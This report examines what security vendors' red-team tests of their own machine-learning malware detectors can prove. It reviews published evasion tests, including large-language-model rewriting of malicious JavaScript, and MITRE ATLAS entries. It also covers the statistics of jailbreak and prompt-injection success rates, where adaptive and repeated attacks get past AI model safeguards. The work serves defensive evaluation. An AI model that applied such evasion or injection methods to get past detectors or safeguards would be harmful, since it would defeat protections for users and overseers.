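# What vendor self-red-teaming of security machine learning can and cannot establish

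## What is being tested when a vendor attacks its own detector?

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance to steal data or encrypt a company's files and hold them for ransom. Security vendors sell products that try to detect it, and machine learning now does much of the detection. Attackers respond by changing their files until the products let them through. Some vendors therefore try this first, by having their own staff, or people they direct, play the attacker and try to get malicious files past the company's detector. Security people call such exercises red-teaming. Self-red-teaming, or self-testing for short, is red-teaming that a company does on its own product or model.

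"Detector" can mean a single statistical model or a whole product that includes the model as one of many parts. A result about the model may not hold for the product.

### From a file to a verdict

The oldest way to recognize malware is by its signature, a pattern such as a particular run of bytes that identifies a known malicious file. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, explain why signatures cannot keep up with new malware. Each signature fits only specific malware and can take analysts a lot of work to write, yet most files are new to the vendor. One study the survey cites found that 94% of the applications on a sample of 100 million machines appeared on only one machine. A learned model is useful because it can generalize to files that nobody has examined.

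A malware detector can be dynamic or static. A dynamic detector runs the file, usually in a virtual machine, and records what it does. A static detector classifies the file from its contents without running it, which is faster and safer. Most published self-testing of malware models concerns static detectors.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete static detector built for research. The detector's software turns each Windows program into a list of 2,568 numbers, called features. These record properties such as the file's size, how random its bytes look, whether it contains any of 76 telltale strings or patterns, what its headers contain, and whether it carries a valid-looking digital signature. A model made of several hundred decision trees, trained on 2.6 million labeled files, converts the list into a score. The detector labels a file z malicious when the score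 h(φ(z)) reaches a chosen threshold t, where φ(z) is the file's list of features and h is the model.

The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Lowering the threshold t raises both. With t set to allow a 1% false positive rate, the EMBER2024 model caught 94.48% of the malicious files in its test set.

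A false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms on a network with a million harmless files. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, a white paper by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, says that even one false positive in a million can have serious consequences, since a product that acts on its own verdicts may delete a driver that the operating system needs. Vendors therefore set the threshold high and accept that some malware will score just below it. A file that "evades" a detector may still have received a high score. An evasion rate published without the matching false positive rate is hard to interpret, because the same model will have a lower evasion rate at a lower threshold.

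Average detection rates also hide poor performance on hard cases. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files, had detected at first. On ordinary test files, a random malicious file scored higher than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time, compared with 95.4% on these files. The measure the researchers prefer, which accounts for how many alarms are false, fell from 0.997 to 0.572 out of 1. Part of that drop occurred because the harder test had about 48 harmless files for each malicious one, while the ordinary test had equal numbers.

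### One file in a layered product

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) traces a real file through a commercial product, Windows Defender Antivirus. At 11:17 a.m. on October 24, 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded what looked like a Flash update from a malicious website. The file was ransomware, soon known as Bad Rabbit, and too new to have a signature of its own. The software on the user's machine flagged the file as suspicious and queried Microsoft's cloud service. Models there, using a description of the file, also rated it suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block. The service then had the machine lock the file and upload it. Within seconds, a neural network that analyzed the file itself put the probability of malware at 81.6%. The default threshold for blocking was 90%, a level chosen to avoid false positives, so the product let the file run.

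Meanwhile, the service ran its own copy of the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing what a program does. Another neural network, which also used this observed behavior, scored the file at 90.7%, and the service began to block it. Nine customers had already encountered the file without protection. When another customer, in Ukraine, downloaded it at 11:31, the product blocked it immediately.

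The network that scored the file at 81.6% missed it. The product as a whole missed it nine times before blocking it 14 minutes after the first encounter, which protected the tenth customer but not the first. This is Microsoft's own account of a case it chose to describe, but it shows why fooling one model need not defeat the product, and why "the other layers will catch it" is an incomplete answer.

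Other files will be checked by other layers. Microsoft's current documentation lists, among many others, an emulator that unpacks a file and examines how it would behave, and behavior monitoring that watches running programs and can block what they do. Some vendors also use human analysts. Kaspersky groups the unknown files that reach its laboratory by similarity, labels what it can automatically, and leaves the remaining groups to human experts. Microsoft advises customers who stage mock attacks to demand one test without human analysts and a separate one with them, so that the analysts' work isn't credited to the software.

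A component test attacks one model alone, while a product test attacks the whole deployed system with all its layers. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit body that sets rules for testing security products, makes much the same distinction. Its *Whole-Product Testing Guidelines* (2016) recommend testing the product as a whole over adding up the results of its parts, because layers often work together to stop a threat, which separate tests cannot show, and because one layer may stop part of an attack while the rest infects the machine.

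A component test may understate the protection a customer gets, but it may also overstate it. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, and found that the weaknesses often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it had to process data they were never meant to handle. Testing each model separately may not reveal such a fault, and improving each one separately does not fix it. Their examples come from computer vision, but the point about combining outputs also applies to malware detection.

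VirusTotal results fall between the two kinds of test, though they can be mistaken for verdicts on products. VirusTotal cautions that vendors very often configure their engines specially for the service, with stronger heuristics or unreleased signatures, and that these engines sometimes behave differently from the versions on sale.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

Evasion means altering a malicious input so that it gets past a detector and still works as intended. Packing, a common and much older technique, can have this effect. It compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears only when it runs. A vendor cannot simply block all packed programs, because legitimate companies also pack their software to protect intellectual property and prevent license abuse, as Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues point out in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*. Packing is mainly a problem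 for static models, which examine the packed file without running it. An emulator or a sandbox runs the program, which may expose the real code.

Tests of evasion differ in how much they let the attacker know. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three levels in its official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning:

- In a white-box test the attacker knows the whole model, including its design and training data. Few real attackers are so well informed, but the test shows how the system fares in the worst case.
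- In a gray-box test the attacker knows part of the system, such as which features the model uses.
- In a black-box test the attacker can only submit inputs and see what comes back, either a score or, in the stricter version, a bare verdict.

A vendor can run all three against its own model, while an outsider usually has to start with black-box access. The number of attempts also matters. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with thorough knowledge of the system, and suggest that a system should stop responding after several bad inputs. A test that allows unlimited tries against a bare model does not account for any such defense.

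An attacker without access to the real model may build or borrow a substitute, prepare the attack against it, and then try the attack on the real model. This is called a transfer attack. Vendors and researchers sometimes test only a stand-in, a model built to resemble the deployed one, and report the result. This proves less than a transfer attack because the attack is never tried on the deployed model. How much the result shows about the deployed model depends on how closely the stand-in resembles it, which readers outside the company can rarely check.

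### Changed numbers and working files

A static model classifies a program using a list of numbers, called features, that describe it. A tester can therefore alter the numbers directly, looking for a change that switches the model's verdict from "malicious" to "harmless". This is convenient, but the altered list may not correspond to any real file. For example, a tester could lower the number for file size without changing the numbers that describe the file's contents, with no guarantee that a working program matches the new list.

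Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalized the distinction in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A feature-space attack starts from a file z's feature list, x = φ(z), and seeks a change δ such that the model misclassifies x + δ. A problem-space attack seeks a transformation T of the real file such that the model misclassifies φ(T(z)). The first does not readily lead to the second because φ cannot simply be run backwards. Different files can share a list, and some lists belong to no file. The problem-space attacker must also use only changes they are able to make, preserve the program's behavior, keep the program plausible to a person who inspects it, and ensure that the changes survive routine processing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

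The second condition is hard to verify because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore treat two versions as equivalent if both pass a set of tests. The reliability of any published count of "working" evasive files depends on the tests used.

Feature-space results are still useful for exploring how far a model could be pushed in theory, but they cause problems when readers take them for results about files. *DeepTrust* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious Android apps, used a benchmark that tests the two separately, with one track for altered feature lists and another for real modified apps.

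*Phantomware* (2026) briefly argues that the gap can be total. Let V(m) be the set of all variants of a malicious file m that keep its function, and let D(v) be 1 if the detector flags a variant v and 0 if it does not. The successful evasions are the members of V(m) for which D(v) = 0. If the detector flags every working variant, there are no evasions for any method to find. Finding one evasion proves that evasion is possible, but a tester who finds none usually cannot tell whether none exist or the search was poor.

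### Why vendors run the tests

The simplest purpose of a self-test is to find faults and fix them. A white-box component test suits this purpose, even if no criminal will ever have that access, because it exposes more weaknesses and helps engineers locate them.

A second purpose is to produce training data. In adversarial training, developers add altered examples to the training set with their correct labels, so that the model learns to recognize them. NIST counts this among the more promising defenses but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. For a malware detector, that can mean more false alarms. *Phantomware*, for example, aims to supply detectors with extra training examples of emerging malware.

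Vendors also use test results to persuade buyers. CrowdStrike's *Defending Against Malware with Machine Learning* tells prospective buyers that the company's engine achieved 99.5 percent detection rates and has gone through regular independent public testing. Microsoft's documentation mentions "consistent top scores in industry tests". Both companies cite outside tests, presumably because buyers discount a vendor's own. ESET (2011), itself an antivirus company, observed that marketing departments took a particular interest in comparative detection figures, and asked who would believe one vendor's account of its rivals' performance based on its own tests. There seems little reason to trust a vendor's account of its own performance any more than that.

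What an evasion rate means depends on the purpose of the test. Engineers looking for faults would consider a test productive if 60% of their altered files got past the model, but the same figure in a sales brochure would be very damaging. An internal exercise and a published result can both be honest and still have very different aims.

### The evidence to set beside a self-test

The great advantage of a self-test is that the vendor has access to the model, the training data and the deployed product. The weakness is that the vendor also chooses the test and decides whether to disclose the result.

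Outside researchers supply a second kind of evidence when they find bypasses, or ways past a product. NIST's examples include a universal evasion of the security company Cylance's malware model, and an attack on Proofpoint's email protection that researchers developed on a substitute model. NIST also lists evasions that a vendor, Palo Alto Networks, reported against detectors of malicious network traffic. All of these demonstrate that evasion was possible, and NIST states that they did not result in attacks in the wild.

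Test laboratories, by contrast, compare products under common conditions. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti Malware Solutions* (2019) describes such testing as the critical link between vendor and user, and warns that opaque or unfair tests can mislead buyers and leave them badly protected. Readers cannot tell from a laboratory's name alone what kind of test a report describes or how independent it was. AV-TEST's *FireEye Detection Test* (2019) examined only the static detection of a single command-line scanner, which makes it closer to a component test than a product test, and the laboratory lists it under "Commissioned tests". Evidence is fully independent when the tested company does not pay its author, direct the work, or have the power to suppress the findings. Much laboratory work meets only some of these conditions.

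The last kind of evidence comes from observing real attacks. Only this kind shows what attackers do rather than what they could do, but observers miss attacks that leave no trace. In one case that NIST describes, researchers searched the web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found some evasion attempts, most of them quite simple. The search missed any page that had fooled the detector into confidently marking it harmless.

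## What have security vendors published about attacking their own detectors?

Four security companies, Endgame, McAfee, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, have published tests in which their own researchers chose the attacks and tried them on a machine-learning detector. The targets ranged from a demonstration model to a classifier behind a commercial service. The companies generally disclosed less about tests that came closer to a product. The measured results all date from before 2025, and the models have probably changed since, so the results don't show how well today's products resist attack.

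### Research papers from Endgame and McAfee

Endgame's researchers wanted to see how far an attacker could get with only a detector's verdicts. In *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2017) built a program that learned by trial and error which changes would get a malicious Windows file past a static detector. They attacked what they called a "toy model", which they trained on 100,000 malicious and harmless files and released with their code. They report no attack on Endgame's commercial detector.

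The program trained on up to 100,000 malicious files. The researchers then tested it on 200 others, allowing up to 20 changes per file. It got 32 files (16%) past the detector when given only its verdicts, and 28 (14%) when given its scores. Random changes, with no learning, got an average of 26 (13%) through. A difference of six files could easily be luck, so the experiment shows that simple changes could fool the model but gives little evidence that learning improved the attack.

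Anderson and colleagues expected lower evasion rates in practice, because their attack program described files by the same features as the detector, which a real attacker might not know. They set the detector's threshold at 0.9, which they say corresponds to a conservative false positive rate, but they don't give the rate. They chose changes that should preserve a program's behavior, but they don't report checking that the altered files still ran.

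To see whether the evasions also worked against other detectors, they uploaded 20 altered files to VirusTotal. The median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 31 of 63 to 18. Twenty files is a small sample, and VirusTotal's engines can differ from the products on sale.

They suggested adversarial training as a remedy but did not report trying it, so the paper has no figure for the effect of retraining. Their survey of earlier work mentions a study that found that such retraining had limited effect.

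In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, McAfee researchers Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) attacked one of the company's own models, a neural network trained on millions of samples. The network judged a program by 491 features that recorded the program's calls to operating-system functions. These features came from logs of the program's activity, so the network was closer to a dynamic detector than a static one. The researchers describe the network as proprietary, disclose little of its design and name no product that used it.

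They tried three levels of knowledge on 28,874 malware samples:

- With full knowledge of the network, they cut its detection rate to 9.9%.
- With knowledge of the exact features, and a substitute model on which to prepare the attack, they cut it to 14.7%.
- With knowledge that the network used system calls, but not of how it turned them into numbers, they cut it only to 69.5%.

They left a black-box test for future work.

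These altered samples were lists of numbers, not working files. The researchers only added calls to the lists, reasoning that a program with extra calls would still do its job. They tested the attack on just one real malicious program. A security researcher altered its source code, and the network's confidence that it was malware fell from 98.43% to zero. This shows that the attack can work on a real program, but not how often it would.

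Huang and colleagues also convert their rates into counts, such as 26,015 evasions in the white-box test. That count includes every sample the network failed to flag, even any it would have missed without an attack. The network missed 11.7% of a separate set of unaltered malware.

The most useful part of the paper is its comparison of four defenses, because it reports false alarms as well as detection rates. A company that published only the detection rates could have presented all four as improvements. Adversarial training raised detection of altered samples from 30.4% to 93.1% and left detection of ordinary malware almost unchanged. A defense that compressed the 491 features into 19 detected 91.3% of altered samples but wrongly flagged about a third of harmless ones. The other two defenses detected fewer than 60% of altered samples and wrongly flagged 41% and 57% of harmless ones.

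In the best result, the false positive rate fell from 3.6% to either 0.5% (in the paper's table of results) or 0.2% (in its text) after adversarial training. Both figures are still above the 0.1% that many detection tasks require. The researchers don't report attacking the retrained network again. They warn that adversarial training works less well against attack methods left out of the training, and they call defending against an attacker who adapts an open challenge.

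### CrowdStrike's percentages

McAfee published a technical paper about a network it would not describe in full. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) is an article for current and prospective customers, with far fewer numbers. The company says it red-teams its own malware classifiers with an automated system that can generate millions of altered malicious files. Some attacks come from its own threat researchers and others from outsiders who publish their methods. Unlike McAfee's altered lists, the files are working programs, which makes the exercise more realistic.

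CrowdStrike's main result is that adding such files to the training data brought a 19% increase in "retention of malware samples at high confidence levels". The company doesn't define retention, but presumably it means that a malicious file keeps a high score after someone has altered it. The article gives no starting rate, and the 19% could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the classifier originally retained half the files, the new rate would be 59.5% in the first case and 69% in the second. The article also omits the number of files and the score that counts as high confidence.

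CrowdStrike also reports that its detection rate rose from 80% to 90% as it added more altered files to the training data, which halved the share of malware it missed. It measured this on a subset of data that it selected to resemble real-world samples. The company says that it held the false positive rate fixed, which is the right way to make such a comparison, and that the gain held across a wide range of false positive rates. The text gives neither the rate nor the range.

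The article also omits the size of the subset and how it was selected, and it is unclear whether the subset contained altered files or ordinary malware. The article gives a couple of examples of alterations but no full list of attacks. It reports that retraining helped, but not what share of altered files evaded the classifier before or after retraining.

CrowdStrike says that static machine learning is only one layer of its product and that the layers together are difficult to get around. That may well be true, but the company reports no test of the altered files against the other layers. It cites an outside award for stopping 100% of ransomware with no false positives, but the award concerned the product, not this experiment.

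### Palo Alto Networks and the rewritten scripts

Palo Alto Networks was more open about how badly one of its own models did. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, from the company's Unit 42 research group, describes a test of the company's classifier for malicious JavaScript. The team had a large language model rewrite malicious scripts step by step. On "a few hundred" scripts, the rewriting changed the classifier's verdict from malicious to harmless 88% of the time.

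To check that the rewritten scripts still worked, the team used the company's own tool to simulate what each one would do and discarded any whose behavior had changed. That is a better check than Endgame or McAfee reported for their main results, though it depends on how much of a script's behavior the tool can detect. The attack also used the classifier's score to choose each step, an advantage that many real attackers lack.

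The researchers say the rewriting also greatly reduced the number of VirusTotal engines that detected the scripts, but they publish counts for only one example. Thirteen engines had flagged that script before it was rewritten, and none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later.

The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024) covered the study that December and repeated the 88% figure. The 10,000 in its title refers to rewritten scripts that Unit 42 produced to retrain the classifier. The 88% comes from the few hundred in the attack, so the two figures together don't imply nearly 9,000 successful evasions.

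For the retraining, the team started from phishing scripts collected in 2021 or earlier and tested the new classifier on real malicious scripts from 2022 onward. This is a sensible design, because a vendor's model always has to detect malware that appeared after its training. The detection rate rose by 10%. As with CrowdStrike's 19%, the researchers give no starting rate, and they don't say whether they mean percentage points. They also give no false positive rate, so some of the gain may have come with more false alarms.

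Unit 42 does not report rewriting another few hundred scripts to test the retrained classifier, which would have been the obvious follow-up to the 88% result. The 10% improvement was measured on malware that criminals had already written, so it cannot show how much of the original weakness remains.

Palo Alto Networks says a retrained detector now runs in its web-filtering service and catches tens of thousands of JavaScript attacks a week. The weekly count shows that the detector is in use, but not what share of attacks it misses. The deployed version was trained on "tens of thousands" of rewritten scripts, while the experiment used 10,000, so the experiment's 10% figure may not apply exactly to the deployed version.

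The same group has published a more confident account with less evidence. In an article on Empire, a hacking toolkit used by both criminals and professional security testers, Unit 42 describes a detector for the traffic between infected computers and the people controlling them. The team generated varied traffic to imitate attackers who try to evade detection, and trained the detector on it. The article says the detector can defeat evasion and calls a good detection rate on such traffic "guaranteed". The method is reasonable and may work well, but the article gives no detection, evasion or false positive rates that outsiders could use to judge it.

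### What a catalog entry can hide

Many people learn about vendors' self-tests secondhand, from a public catalog of attacks on AI systems called MITRE ATLAS. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, runs the catalog and labels each case study as either an exercise or an incident. Broadly, an exercise is a test or demonstration, and an incident happened outside one. In one incident, two people in China fooled a tax office's facial recognition system and collected $77 million by fraud. The July 2026 release (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) contains 68 case studies. Exercises are much more common than incidents, with 29 exercises and eight incidents among the first 17 case studies and the latest 20.

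MITRE's older catalog of hacking techniques is stricter and excludes techniques known only from laboratories or red-team exercises, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Contribute* page. Security staff used to that rule could easily assume that it also applies to the AI catalog. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a company that trains security professionals, describes all 68 entries as "real-world case studies".

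The exercise label is also a poor guide to how realistic the target was. MITRE applies it to outside researchers' attack on Cylance's antivirus product, which was on sale at the time, and to tests of models that nobody sold. It also applies the label to a case in which a researcher planted a booby-trapped add-on for an AI assistant and 16 real users ran it. The incident label is no more precise. One incident is a configuration mistake at the facial recognition company Clearview AI that outside researchers, not criminals, discovered.

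In October 2025 MITRE began to grade the evidence for each technique in its ATLAS catalog, using three grades defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that visitors can now filter the catalog by grade, which helps people find the techniques that real attackers have used. But each grade applies to a technique, so it doesn't show whether a particular vendor's test reached a real product.

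Two entries about Palo Alto Networks, both from 2020, show why that matters. The first concerns a detector of malicious web traffic. MITRE gives the target as "Palo Alto Networks malware detection system", but the entry's description says the company's researchers built a stand-in model from a published academic design. They trained it on data similar to the production model's, and it performed about as well as the production model.

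MITRE ATLAS then breaks the test into steps, which don't make clear whether the researchers attacked the live system. One step describes the new model as a "proxy for the target model", with a detection rate of about 99% and a false positive rate of about 0.01%. A later step describes "online evasion" of a spyware detection model, which could mean that they did attack the live system. The more natural reading is that they attacked only the proxy, because the description mentions no other target. The detection model classified the altered traffic as harmless with more than 80% confidence. The entry doesn't record how many altered samples the researchers tried or what share succeeded.

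The second entry concerns a detector of the web addresses that some malware generates automatically so that infected computers can find their controller. MITRE again names a Palo Alto Networks detector as the target. The steps show that the researchers used a publicly available model. The model initially had more than 70% accuracy on only 16 of 64 malware families. After the researchers altered the addresses, its detection rate fell below 25% on all 16. According to the summary, the technique evades most machine-learning detectors of this kind, but the steps record a test of only one.

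Such a mistake can spread to other databases. AVID's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, copies MITRE's description of the first test and lists the company's detection system as the affected system. Anyone who searches by target will find what looks like a successful attack on a commercial product, and will learn that the test used a stand-in only by reading the description. The overstatement makes the vendor's product look weaker than the test showed.

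Vendors have reasons to want a place in the catalog. Trend Micro publicized MITRE's acceptance of one of its case studies and noted that only 31 had been accepted since 2020. That case study described an attack on cloud infrastructure, not a test of Trend Micro's own detector. Vendors also help develop the catalog. Cunningham and Dotter list CrowdStrike and Microsoft among 16 companies that contributed to its latest expansion, which added more than 20 case studies.

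The catalog also lists Microsoft as a self-tester, but the systems it attacked were not malware detectors. In two entries from 2020, its red teams attacked an internal cloud service and a new product that classified images. Neither entry includes a success rate or a link to a fuller report. In a more informative entry from May 2026, Microsoft's security researchers found that a single malicious instruction could let an attacker run code on a machine that used Semantic Kernel, the company's software for building AI agents. The flaw has a public identification number and a fix, so customers can check whether their version is safe. Such a check is easier to provide for a faulty piece of code than for a detector that misjudges an unknown share of files.

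### The vendors' tests compared

Kaspersky also attacked one of its own malware models in a 2021 test. How to interpret the results depends on what the attackers knew. Vendors with worse results may have had commercial reasons to keep them private.

| Test | Target | Main result | Missing information | Remedy or reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame, 2017 (Anderson and colleagues) | Demonstration model, released with its code | 13% to 16% of 200 files got through | False positive rate; check that altered files worked | Advice to retrain, with no figures |
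| McAfee, 2019 (Huang and colleagues) | Proprietary neural network; no product named | Detection fell to 9.9%, 14.7% or 69.5%, depending on the attacker's knowledge | Black-box results; success rate on real programs; fresh attack after retraining | Retraining raised detection of altered samples from 30.4% to 93.1% |
| Palo Alto Networks, web traffic, 2020 (MITRE ATLAS) | Apparently a stand-in model | Altered traffic passed as harmless with over 80% confidence | Number of altered samples; evasion rate | None |
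| Palo Alto Networks, web addresses, 2020 (MITRE ATLAS) | Publicly available model | Detection fell below 25% on 16 malware families | Any result for the company's own detector | Suggestion that vendors use the technique to test detectors before release |
| CrowdStrike, 2023 (CrowdStrike) | Its own malware classifiers | 19% better retention; detection up from 80% to 90% on a selected subset | Sample counts; starting rate for retention; value of the false positive rate; full attack list; evasion rate | Retraining; other layers of the product |
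| Palo Alto Networks, JavaScript, 2024 (Unit 42) | Its own script classifier | 88% of verdicts flipped on a few hundred scripts | False positive rate; fresh attack after retraining | Retraining raised detection of later malware by 10%; a retrained detector is in use |
| Palo Alto Networks, Empire traffic, undated (Unit 42) | Its own traffic detector | No figures | Detection, evasion and false positive rates | Promise that the detector can defeat evasion |

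## What can a single published result prove?

Unit 42 flipped 88% of its JavaScript classifier's verdicts, but one working script would have been enough to prove that the classifier could be evaded. If every script had failed, the team could not have concluded that the classifier was secure, because another method, or more time with the same one, might have worked.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers often use red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". Such a proof holds only under the conditions tested. Unit 42's result, for instance, applies only to attackers who can see the classifier's scores.

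A reported attack must also have actually succeeded. For malware, this means the altered file must still work. In tests of AI chatbots, a "judge", often another AI model, decides whether an attack succeeded, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time, but the judge's errors make their failure rates appear to be 60% and 46%. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, even a perfectly safe system will appear to fail 1% of the time.

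Failed attacks are harder to interpret. In June 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant to try to trick it into leaking a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that such attacks had become much harder. He still advised against using these systems where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

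### Does an admission deserve more trust?

When a vendor reports a weakness in its own product, rivals can quote the report and customers may hesitate to buy. The vendor therefore has little motive to invent a weakness, so readers reasonably believe an admission more readily than a boast. This reasoning applies only when the admission harms the vendor, and Endgame lost very little by showing that its "toy model" was easy to fool.

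Palo Alto Networks published its 88% figure alongside news of a retrained detector that customers could already use. In admitting the weakness, the company was therefore also advertising the fix, which looks more valuable when the "before" figure is worse. The existence of the weakness is still believable, but its size and the quality of the fix need separate evidence.

The same pattern appears in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, in which the AI developer Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Some tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads, such as a web page. When the model used a browser without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios. With the strongest safeguards, none succeeded. Without safeguards, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 had succeeded in 81 scenarios, so admitting the 11 failures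 also makes the new model look good.

A vendor's admission of weakness is more convincing when the result still looks bad after the fix. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a breach rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt in one setting, and safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%.

### How much does a clean test rule out?

A run of failed attempts still puts an upper bound on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts will fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. If the true rate were higher, all n attempts would fail less than 5% of the time.

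After 300 straight failures, the upper bound on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is about 1%. But attackers can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 87% when p = 1% and k = 200. A persistent attacker may therefore still usually get through a system that has survived 300 attempts. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 200 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester would need about 11,700 straight failures, or about 58 for each try the attacker gets.

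| Success rate per try | Straight failures needed to rule out a higher rate | Chance of success within 10 tries | Chance of success within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 29 | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.1% | 2% |

The top two rows match the shares of malware that CrowdStrike's model missed before and after retraining. Retraining halves the chance that an attacker with one try succeeds, but it only lowers the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries from 89% to 65%. Lowering that chance to 10% would require a miss rate of about 1%.

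Comparing two published success rates can also be misleading if the methods had different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting an AI model to comply with requests it should refuse. One scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first could draw on 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. In their own experiment, repeating each request 50 times without a jailbreak worked for 83% of requests on one model, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak.

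### How far should a result change a reader's mind?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should shift belief between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If a reader considers rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, and 520 prompts then produce no failures, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. The same result is weaker evidence when the possible rates are lower. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate drops only to about 44%.

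Kaur also argues that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is compatible with the idea of an existence proof, because one failure proves that the system can fail but is much weaker evidence of how often it does. One failure in 520 prompts would reassure someone who feared a 1% failure rate, since that rate would produce about five. In the example above, the probability of the higher rate would fall to about 13%, compared with 7% after a clean test.

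For very rare failures, running more prompts soon becomes impractical. One alternative is an attack that better separates weak systems from strong ones. In another of Kaur's examples, a skilled campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. If prompts from a fixed set succeeded 0.1% of the time against the weak system and 0.05% against the strong one, thousands would have to fail in a row to shift the odds as much. But if the campaign beat weak and strong systems equally often, its failure would not help tell them apart.

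Testers should try an attack on a system they know to be weak and publish how often it works. Kaur finds that AI laboratories routinely build weak models for reference but almost never report how often attacks on them work. A security vendor could use an old version of its detector as the weak system.

Testers can also record more than pass or fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query will produce an unwanted behavior. They found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested.

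### When attempts are not independent

The formulas above assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, the attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, we would expect at least one success in about 27 scenarios. Only 13 had one, presumably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

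For a given average success rate, this kind of unevenness always means fewer targets fall than the simple formula predicts. This is less reassuring if attackers can choose their targets, because they will look for the weak ones.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) allow the chance of success to differ between requests. In their model, the share of harmful requests that the AI model has not yet answered shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of tries per request. When many requests have almost no chance of success, α is small and extra tries raise the attacker's success rate only slowly. Using 100 tries per request, the researchers predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.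 They also found that one attack did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the 15th, so a ranking based on single tries may change when attackers try repeatedly.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the attempts are correlated. A vendor may make 300 test files by altering 12 original programs in 25 ways each, and files from the same original will tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of files by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 files are equivalent to about 88 independent files, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

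It therefore matters what a tester counts as one trial. Anthropic's clean browser test covered 129 scenarios with ten tries in each. Counting every try as an independent trial gives an upper bound of about 0.23%, while counting each scenario as one trial gives 2.3%. The second figure is safer, because tries within a scenario are probably related. By the same reasoning, Kaur counts a hundred prompts from a human expert, each building on the last, as one trial.

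Treating repeated attacks as independent is sometimes a fair approximation. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that repeated prompt injections against one small AI model were close to independent. About half of single attempts worked, and the estimated chance of at least one success rose to 86% after three tries and 99.6% after ten. The correlation between attempts varies from system to system, so testers need to measure and publish it.

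### Attackers adapt, and settings change

A more serious problem is that attackers learn from failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI models on 1,024 tasks with prompt injections written in advance, which succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of the tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise the injection and try up to 64 times, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%.

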